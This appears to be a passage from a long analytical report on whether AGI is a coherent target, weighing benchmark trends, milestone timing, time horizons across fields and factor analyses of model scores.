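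There is much less support for the idea that models are converging on the human range of abilities, partly because they are gaining some abilities that people lack. Few people, if any, could work out a protein's shape from a long string of amino acids, so a model that learns to do this becomes more general without becoming more like a person. The same models can also lack abilities that almost everyone has, such as remembering last week's conversation.

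The mix of skills in human jobs could still push AI development towards the human range of abilities. An employer who wants to replace an office manager needs a system that can do nearly everything the manager does, including tasks missing from the job description. But employers can also rearrange the work, since the job was designed for a human. They might give the scheduling and correspondence to a machine and leave quarrels between colleagues to a person.

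The four arguments therefore support a general-purpose system more strongly than a human-level one. If they are right, the system's range of abilities will depend on what people have written down, what customers will pay for and what developers can check automatically. That range should overlap heavily with human abilities, since people wrote the text and do the paid work. The overlap would be weakest in skills that leave little written record, earn little money and are hard to grade.

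## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Evidence can tell the two views apart only if it is more likely under one than the other. Rising benchmark scores, the evidence people cite most often, fit both. The timing of milestones is more useful. If AI learned to do research mathematics and ordinary paid work within a few years of each other, that would favour the natural-target view, while a gap of decades would favour the idealisation view. So far the gaps within computer-based work look like one or two years, although AI has not yet reached several of the later milestones.

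### What each view predicts

In each row of the table, a result that matches one view's prediction counts against the other view. The last column lists results that fit both views.

| Question | Natural-target view | Idealisation view | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do abilities rise together? | A better model is better at nearly everything, including tasks its developers ignored | Abilities rise where developers train them and stall elsewhere | Everything rises because developers work on everything |
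| Does unevenness shrink? | The weakest abilities catch up with the strongest | The gap lasts or widens | Weak abilities reach human level while strong ones move far beyond it |
| Does training transfer? | Practice at one task helps with distant tasks | Practice helps only with similar tasks | Practice at algebra helps with physics |
| Do general models displace specialised ones? | Yes, even in fields with little written material | No, specialists keep many of the most valuable fields | General models win only where the work is mostly text |
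| Do milestones once thought equivalent arrive together? | Within about three years | More than ten years apart | Three to ten years apart |
| Do the effects of AI jump at some level? | Yes, when a system gains the last missing abilities | No, each kind of work changes at its own time | Steady growth while every system is still below that level |

These predictions are less strict than they look in a table, so a single result rarely refutes either view. The natural-target view is compatible with a few stubborn weaknesses, and the idealisation view is compatible with some abilities improving together by coincidence.

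A recent result in robot control favours the view that AGI is a real target. Robots depend on information that people rarely write down, so on the idealisation view a model trained mainly on text should lose to systems built for the purpose. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 beat most such systems on RoboDojo, a test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives its score as 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1, released two months earlier. Anthropic adds that the model also improved at robot tasks on which it had never explicitly trained. This suggests that a general model can transfer its skills to new tasks as well as displace specialised systems, but the evidence for transfer would be stronger if we knew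 how similar those tasks were to the ones in its training.

### How little an expected result can settle

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one view over another. It is the probability of the result if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. Multiplying your original odds by this ratio gives your new odds.

Suppose you think the two views are equally likely, and next year's best model beats this year's on nearly every benchmark. You might have given that result a 95% chance if the natural-target view is right, and still an 85% chance if the idealisation view is right, because developers work hard on every popular benchmark. The ratio of 0.95 to 0.85 is about 1.12, so your odds move from 1:1 to 1.12:1, and your confidence in the natural-target view rises from 50% to about 53%. Five such years in a row would raise it only to about 64%, even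 if each year counted as independent evidence.

A result is stronger evidence when it is much more likely on one view than on the other. Suppose developers give a model extra training in programming alone, and it improves just as much at negotiating contracts. If you gave this a 40% chance on the natural-target view and a 5% chance on the idealisation view, it would be eight times as likely on the first, and seeing it would raise your confidence in the natural-target view from 50% to 89%.

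An unexpected result can be informative even when the expected one isn't. Using the same figures, the chance that most benchmark scores stop rising next year is 5% under the natural-target view and 15% under the other. If that happened, your confidence in the natural-target view would fall to 25%. All these probabilities are invented, and other people would choose different ones, but a result that is almost certain under both views can't change anyone's confidence much.

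### AI-complete problems

In the 1980s, AI researchers called a problem AI-complete if solving it would also solve all the others in the field. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the complete problems of computer science. The usual candidates included understanding language, computer vision and translation.

Translation shows why the idea was attractive. To translate "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide" into French, a translator has to know whether "it" refers to the piano or the door, because "piano" is masculine in French and "door" is feminine. The grammar doesn't settle this, and the answer would change if the last word were "narrow", so the translator needs to know about pianos and doors. Other sentences require knowledge of law, jealousy or cooking, so it seemed that a program able to translate any text would have to understand every subject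 people write about.

A program can learn from millions of sentences that wide things get stuck in narrow openings, and still be unable to organise a house move. Perfect translation might be AI-complete, meaning that it can't be achieved without solving the rest of AI, but developers have built translation good enough to sell without doing so.

The table dates some abilities that people once took as signs of general intelligence.

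| Ability | When AI reached it | System |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1997 | Deep Blue, specialised |
| Beating a top professional at Go | 2016 | AlphaGo, specialised |
| Beating people on a reading-comprehension test | By 2018 | Early language models |
| Holding a conversation on almost any subject | 2022 | ChatGPT, general-purpose |
| Solving famous open problems in mathematics | 2026 | OpenAI's models, general-purpose |
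| Doing most freelance projects as well as a professional | Not yet | |
| Doing ordinary household chores | Not yet | |

Some of these achievements meant much less than people expected. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out, the models that beat people at reading comprehension were still useless for most tasks.

The mathematical results are more impressive. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten major open problems for a total of roughly $2,000 in computation (Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The Navier–Stokes proof a month later took 88 hours and up to 10,000 agents, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026). A machine did this before it could reliably clean a kitchen, which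 few people in 1997 would have guessed.

The whole list already spans 29 years, which seems to strongly support the idealisation view. Someone who holds the natural-target view can reply that Deep Blue and AlphaGo were specialised programs, so their success showed only that chess and Go are not AI-complete. If we count only general-purpose systems, the list begins in 2022 and spans about four years so far.

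That reply is reasonable but easy to abuse. People often decide that a task never needed intelligence once a machine can do it, and a defender of AGI could dismiss every early milestone this way. A fair test has to name the milestones in advance and use the same general-purpose models for all of them. Research mathematics and paid freelance work come close to meeting these conditions, since tests of both existed by the end of 2025 and the same companies' models have taken both.

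### Mathematics and paid work

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians have already solved the problems, but Epoch keeps most of them private so that models can't find the answers online. Tier 4, the hardest part, has 43 problems, of which two are public (systems-analysis.ru), so Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private ones. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that AI models have now solved every problem in the tier at least once.

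The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, measures the share of real freelance projects on which human evaluators judge an AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, worth $600 each on average (The Decoder). They include software development, architecture, data analysis and video animation (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*).

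| Date | Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Best score on the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | |
| October 2025 | 13% | 2.5% |
| January 2026 | 31% | |
| Spring 2026 | 38% | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | | 15.8% |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | |
| November 2026 | | 41.3% |

The intermediate mathematics scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* in The Decoder. The freelance scores up to mid-2026 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic published Fable 5.2's 41.3% when it released the model in November.

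Two features of FrontierMath could exaggerate the rise in its scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed another 7 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), so earlier models may have lost marks for correct answers. But even if no model could have scored on any of those 19 problems, leaving them out would raise the original 5% only to about 8%. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version. This doesn't seem to have helped its models much, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had.

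A nearly perfect score does not mean that AI can solve every mathematics problem. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems, posed or collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were still open in August 2026. Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. So "research mathematics" is itself a series of milestones, and AI has passed only some of them.

### A bundle coming apart, or a short lag?

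On the idealisation view, the gap between the two tests shows that abilities people assumed would go together are separate. The clearest comparison uses a single model, Astra, which solves almost every problem in Tier 4 but scored only about 21% on the Remote Labor Index in Anthropic's November comparison. A mathematician who could solve those problems could learn most $600 freelance jobs fairly quickly.

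The difference probably arises because reinforcement learning needs a reliable check, and nobody has one for whether a client will like an animation. Tests by METR in November 2026 support this explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

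Abilities can also be uneven within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for customers. The strongest model in one field also may not be the strongest in another. On indexes that combine many benchmarks, Astra leads in mathematics with 170 points but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, with 164 points to 167 (Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

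On the natural-target view, paid work is following the same path as mathematics a little later. The best Tier 4 mathematics score reached 19% in late 2025 and 38% in spring 2026. The best freelance scores on the Remote Labor Index reached similar levels roughly eight months later each time, with 15.8% in mid-2026 and 41.3% in November 2026.

Equal percentages on two tests do not represent equal ability. Human level on the Remote Labor Index may also be well below 100%. If a second, equally good freelancer did every project, and the evaluators always preferred one result to the other, the second freelancer would win only half the time. Ties count as successes, so the real figure would be higher, but 41.3% could be closer to human level than it sounds.

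Some of the improvement also came from the better software that the Center for AI Safety put around the models it tested in mid-2026. However, the three newest models scored 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8% with this software, so the choice of model still mattered a great deal.

### Time horizons in different fields

Using the same unit for all fields is a better way to compare them. METR uses the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the AI often finishes much faster.

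METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in programming, competition mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. For tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate.

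A hundredfold difference sounds enormous, but it can be a fairly short delay. If one field has a horizon k times as long as another, and both double every d months, the delay is

lag = d × log₂(k)

A factor of 40 is about 5.3 doublings, and a factor of 100 is about 6.6. If each doubling takes four months, computer use is between 21 and 27 months behind, which agrees with METR's estimate of about two years.

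If horizons in both fields keep growing at the same rate, one field stays two years behind the other, as the natural-target view would suggest. If the rates differ, the fields move further apart. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving software was doubling the distance or time between failures only about every 20 months. Over five years, a field that doubles every four months improves 32,768-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months improves eightfold. A lasting difference in growth rates would therefore be much better evidence for the idealisation view than a large difference in horizons on one date.

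Horizons are a rough unit, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Two fields with the same doubling time could still be improving at different speeds if one was in the 2-to-30-minute range, where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

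METR also warns that the margins of error are wide. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In the same post, METR put an earlier Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

### Benchmarks and real work

Most of these tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic check, which real work often lacks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI is much less capable in real workplaces than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is widening. Naam's main evidence comes from inside OpenAI, where the length of task its agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart would predict.

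OpenAI's own figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. The table gives the estimated success rates of OpenAI's agents on the company's research tasks.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October figures imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tests in August 2025, so the horizon on real research work at OpenAI lagged METR's benchmark by a little over a year. The true lag may be shorter, because OpenAI's staff know the company's code, while METR times people who are new to each task and so take longer.

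Naam's claim that the gap is widening is less certain. If we fit OpenAI's four figures with the kind of curve METR uses, the length of task that agents could complete at a fixed success rate doubled every three to five months, which is close to METR's recent trend. Naam looks at 80% success instead of success rates below 50%, so both findings could be correct. Agents may be getting better at long tasks without becoming equally dependable at shorter ones, which would matter to an employer who can't check all their work.

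### What spacing would favour each view?

Even if all intellectual abilities had a common root, milestones would not all arrive at once. Companies can't work on everything at the same time, and some skills need new tools or data before a capable model can use them. If the natural-target view is right, we should expect gaps of up to about three years between milestones. A gap of more than ten years would be hard to explain by these delays, because companies would have had dozens of new models and a strong financial incentive to close it. A gap of three to ten years would be consistent with either view.

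By this standard, the eight-month, one-year and two-year delays favour the natural-target view, but less than they seem to, because rapid progress shortens every gap. Suppose ten unrelated abilities would have arrived over 20 years at the old pace of research. If research became ten times faster, they would all arrive within two years, although they still had nothing in common. To rule out this explanation, we would need to know why the slower abilities improved. It would favour the natural-target view if a new model got better at animation without special training in it, and the idealisation view if each kind of freelance work needed its own project.

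Long gaps between AI achievements can also be misleading. A robot that cleans houses needs cheap, reliable hands, and a driverless car needs permission to use the road. If such robots and cars arrive 15 years after a machine that can do research mathematics, the delay may have little to do with intelligence.

The existing tests also mostly cover work that AI does well. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that its benchmarks hardly measure the skills those jobs need. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, but only under a definition that covers work at a computer and leaves out most actual jobs.

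Computer use will provide an earlier test. If METR's two-year delay has held, by around spring 2027 models should be able to complete about half of the screen-based tasks that take a person 100 minutes. By September 2026, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored about 73% on OSWorld 2, a newer version of one of the benchmarks METR used (Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*), but these scores can't be converted into a time horizon without knowing how long the tasks take people.

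## Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and a single general factor accounts for between half and nine tenths of the differences in their scores. But this pattern would also appear if developers improved many unrelated abilities at once, so the general factor is weak evidence that AI has one underlying ability. It is even weaker evidence that any model is close to AGI, because a strong general factor can appear among models that are each much better at some tasks than others.

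### How to find a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. This is a small invented one.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 80 |

The correlation r between two columns is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Here it is 0.8, because the two scores mostly rise together but B and C are in the opposite order in the second column.

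The researchers then rescale the columns so that every benchmark has a variance of 1 (variance is the square of the standard deviation). They look for the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, which is the first principal component. With two positively correlated benchmarks, this is simply their sum, and the second component is their difference. If we divide both by √2 to keep the total variance at 2, the sum has a variance of 1 + r and the difference has a variance of 1 − r. The first component's share of the total is therefore

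(1 + r) / 2

or 90% in this example. A and D differ only in their sum, so D is simply better. B and C have the same sum and differ only in their balance of skills, which makes up the other 10%.

The share of variance explained by the first principal component means little unless we know how many benchmarks were included. Two unrelated benchmarks would give a share of 50%, and ten would give 10%. If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r) / K, so ten benchmarks with correlations of 0.5 would give 55%.

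Chance also produces apparent factors, especially in small samples. Researchers often check for this with parallel analysis, in which they compare the components of the real data with those of random tables of the same size. They keep only the components that are clearly larger than the random ones.

Many of these studies use a related method, factor analysis, which separates the variance that benchmarks have in common from the variance specific to each one. Some studies report the general factor's share of this common variance, which can't be compared with a share of total variance.

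### A cause or a summary?

The method comes from psychology. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces it to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. The first component, or general factor, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores. General factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with each other, and a person's general factor score helps to predict their education, job performance and health.

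Researchers disagree about why the tests correlate. Spearman thought the general factor reflected a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen later linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. On both accounts, the factor causes the correlation, because people who have more of it tend to do better on all the tests.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any such cause. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, independent elements and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests then share about 25 elements, so their correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5. The first component of ten such tests would explain about 55% of the variation in scores, well within the range for real tests, even though nobody has a general ability. Other psychologists suggest that separate abilities strengthen each other as they develop, as reading and vocabulary do. On these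 accounts, the general factor only summarises a person's abilities, as an average mark summarises a pupil's exam results without causing them.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* draws a similar distinction for AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models with many abilities. The natural-target view fits the deep world better, and the idealisation view fits the contingent one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

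### The general factor in AI models

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published the best-known early study in 2024. They analysed 591 language models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, as Krakauer reports. They doubted that the factor measured intelligence and suggested calling it artificial general *achievement*, because the tests mostly reward acquired knowledge.

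Later studies of newer models found even larger shares. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a public leaderboard from July 2026 and fixed the hypotheses before looking at the scores. Zhu's sample has 96 model configurations, so a model with several levels of reasoning effort can appear more than once.

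| Study | Models | Benchmarks | First share | Share if benchmarks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 8% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 10% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 8% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 20% |

The last column assumes a large sample, and chance alone would give a higher figure, particularly for Krakauer. Even so, all these general factors are far too strong to be due to chance. Epoch AI's own analysis gives a lower share, about half the variance, perhaps partly because its benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks, including video games, computer-aided design and questions about videos.

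Zhu's results also bear on whether different definitions of AGI apply to the same systems. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and serving a bank's customers, while the other eight test things like academic knowledge and scientific programming. The four work benchmarks correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other. They didn't form a factor of their own, as they should have if doing a job needed a different ability from passing an exam. A cognitive definition and an economic one would therefore rank current models in roughly the same order, although a model could still meet the first years before the second.

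### One factor or several?

Other researchers have found more factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and identified eight factors, including understanding long documents, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Ryan Burnell and three co-authors found three in a 2023 study of 29 models on 27 tasks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) settles on four. It links mathematical skill mainly to the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning mainly to model size.

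These counts depend heavily on the rule for deciding how many factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues kept components with a variance above 1, which is more than a single benchmark contributes, and also aimed to cover 85% of the total variance. Many components would have a variance above 1 even if 60 models had random scores on 44 tasks. Zhu used the stricter parallel analysis, and only one factor passed. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number. Their method defines the eight skills as uncorrelated, so it could not have found a general factor above them.

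The *ADELE technical blog* attributes much of the disagreement to changes in the set of AI systems researchers test. Adding a few models that are excellent at programming and mediocre at everything else could create a new programming factor.

Even if only one factor passes a strict test, the others may contain useful information. Zhu tried to predict each work benchmark from the other 11. A simple average of their scores explained 77% of the variance between models, and three factors explained 81%. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. However, it appeared only with linear prediction methods. The simple average did better with methods based on decision trees, although these made larger errors here.

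The largest study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), also favours a mixed answer. It analysed more than 4,000 models and compared six possible structures, from fully independent abilities to a single general one. The preferred structure was a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size, but a change that improved results on one benchmark could go with worse results on another.

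### Why newer models look better at everything

The simplest explanation for the correlations is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose release date accounts for 60% of the variance on each of five benchmarks, and the remaining variance is unrelated across benchmarks. A model that outperforms others of its age on one benchmark is then no more likely to do so on another. Yet every pair of benchmarks still has a correlation of 0.6, and the first principal component accounts for 68% of the total variance.

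Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI also compares the ranges of dates that benchmarks cover. METR's time-horizon results run from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

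Researchers can remove the effect of time by measuring how far each model is above or below the trend for its release date. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line trend accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of the five benchmarks. Once Krakauer removed it, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71. So models that are above the trend on one benchmark tend to be above it on the others.

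Zhu made a similar adjustment. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points, just short of the 15 Zhu had predicted. The result is very uncertain, with a margin of error from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu included each model only once, the drop was 24.1 points.

Removing the effect of time can also remove too much. If one underlying ability really has improved year after year, the adjustment removes that improvement too, as Zhu acknowledges.

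### The effect of model size

In older models, size had a similar effect to release date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined results on 19 small tasks, such as spotting sarcasm, counting objects and recommending films. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, but it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size. If all the correlations were equal, this drop would lower the first component's share of the total variance from about 66% to 51%.

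Kearns then ran a conventional factor analysis with five factors. One dominant factor accounted for 72% of the common variance and rose with model size. Kearns's preferred version instead had two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. Unlike the conventional version, it let model size influence the abilities directly and used an S-shaped curve to relate abilities to scores. The curve treats an improvement from 90% to 95% as larger than one from 50% to 55%, because the last few points on a test are harder to gain.

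Kearns concludes that the original dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size, but another result in the thesis casts doubt on this. A version with the S-shaped curve and no adjustment for size gave nearly the same shares, 41% and 37%. The curve, rather than the adjustment for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. This suggests that the number of large factors a study finds can depend on how it scales the scores.

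### Money, shared data and missing tests

A general factor that remains after adjusting for date and size might still not be a single ability. A company with more money, computing power and skilled staff than its rivals can produce models that are better than others of their time in many fields. Similarly, rich countries tend to have both good roads and good hospitals because they can afford both, even though building roads and treating patients are separate abilities.

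Language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their scores could correlate because the tests draw on the same material, which would be an AI version of Thomson's theory. In addition, Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models, so thousands of entries provide much less independent evidence than they seem to.

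Developers also design new models with well-known benchmarks in mind, as Krakauer notes. If every company works on the same 12 benchmarks, the companies that work hardest will do well on all 12, even if the benchmarks have nothing else in common.

The most serious gap may be in the abilities that the benchmarks don't measure, because a factor analysis can't detect them. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models several tests from neuropsychology, including picture puzzles in which the player has to find the rule behind a grid of shapes. The models' scores on these puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result suggests that the benchmarks might miss an ability, but doesn't establish it.

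Learning from experience may be another ability that lags behind the rest. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and reported that the models struggle to learn from their attempts. Benchmarks made up only of one-off questions would miss this weakness.

Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual that no model has been trained for, and checking whether scores on it still follow the general factor. They should in a deep world and probably wouldn't in a contingent one. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Researchers also pay more attention to new tests on which the best models do badly, which could make the general factor look weaker than it is.

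### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has already peaked, based on how the first component's share changed over time on four benchmarks. These cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | First share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

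In Krakauer's interpretation, companies at first all built larger models and trained them on more text, so all abilities rose together. They then started to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length or to use tools, and abilities began to improve at different rates.

The last figure would be important evidence for the idealisation view if it were reliable, but four models are far too few. Even if their scores on the four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component's share would still average about 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis cannot work on so small a sample. The best models were also close to the maximum score on some of these tests. Once most models score above 90%, the remaining differences are largely luck, which is enough to lower the correlations.

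A somewhat better comparison uses five benchmarks, with seven models in each period. The share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second. Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain this, because each period was short. But two samples of seven could easily differ by chance. Zhu's figure of 79% in July 2026 comes from different benchmarks, so we can't use it to tell whether the factor has weakened slightly, but the factor has clearly not collapsed.

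Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. After removing it from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24.

Removing the general factor would by itself produce nearly the same average correlation. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in that factor, so removing it is much like measuring each score relative to the model's own average. No model can be above its own average on every benchmark, and with five benchmarks the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests smaller groups of related skills below the general factor.

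### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model a single score for general capability. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models score close to zero on the hard ones and later models get nearly everything right on the easy ones.

The index links tests through models that took more than one. Suppose an old model and a recent one have never taken the same test, but a third model has taken both an easy test that the old model took and a hard test that the recent one took. The third model's results show how much harder the second test is, so the index can compare the other two models.

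Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which controls how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

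The table shows the effect of the slope for ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the single capability number explained 71% of the variance between models on average, and on those with more than 40 it explained 81%. The capability of the best models rose by a steady 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

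Epoch AI's ranking of models does not seem to depend much on its choice of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) ranks 74 models using separate data from individual attempts at tasks, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.84.

One number can therefore describe a model's scores quite well. But the formula assumes that each model has one general capability, so its success can't show what that capability consists of. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and say they made it for simplicity. A good fit is also easier to achieve across a wide range of models, since almost any sensible scale would rank GPT-5 above a model from 2020.

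The formula's errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than it predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's principal component analysis showed a similar split. Models scored high on its second component if they were good at operating computers and other agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The component was barely distinguishable from chance, but it fits Anthropic's focus on programming agents.

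Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) confirms the pattern using separate indexes for the two fields, although the gap in mathematics had shrunk to one point or less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These results suggest that a company's priorities affect which abilities improve, as they would in a contingent world.

Epoch AI's index is also unsuitable for checking whether a model has reached AGI. It rates a task as difficult if other AI models do badly on it, even if a child would find it easy, so no particular score corresponds to human level. The separate indexes for mathematics and programming can't show whether AI is improving faster in one field than the other, because they have been scaled to match the general index, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

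### What a general factor means for AGI

Correlations measure whether models come in the same order on different tests, and ignore how high the scores are. Imagine three successive models.

| | Mathematics | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 50 | 90 |
| First model | 60 | 10 |
| Second model | 75 | 15 |
| Third model | 90 | 20 |

The correlation between the models' scores in mathematics and clock reading is exactly 1, so the general factor accounts for 100% of the variance. Yet every model is better than people at mathematics and very bad at reading clocks, and the gap between the two scores grows from 50 points to 70. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with the unevenness of existing models, because abilities can rise together without the gaps between them narrowing.

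The share of variance that the general factor explains doesn't measure generality either. It depends on how much the members of a group differ in overall ability, compared with how much they differ in their balance of skills. If several companies built AGIs that were equally capable overall but had slightly different strengths, their scores would have hardly any general factor. Krakauer suggests that if models were approaching AGI, a single component should come to dominate their scores. But the general factor explains 40–60% of the variance in people's scores and usually more in AI models' scores, so by that measure today's models would be more general than we are.

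The general factor does count against the most extreme version of the idealisation view, in which progress in one field would not help predict progress in others. If a new model beats earlier models at science questions, it will probably also beat them at programming and office work. A general index is therefore useful for comparing models and roughly predicting their results on tests they haven't taken.

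The correlations are much less useful for explaining *why* abilities rise together, because both views can account for them. Training experiments are better evidence, since researchers can train one ability and see which others improve. So far, gains in those experiments have carried over to other abilities only inconsistently.

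## Does AGI work as an event to forecast?

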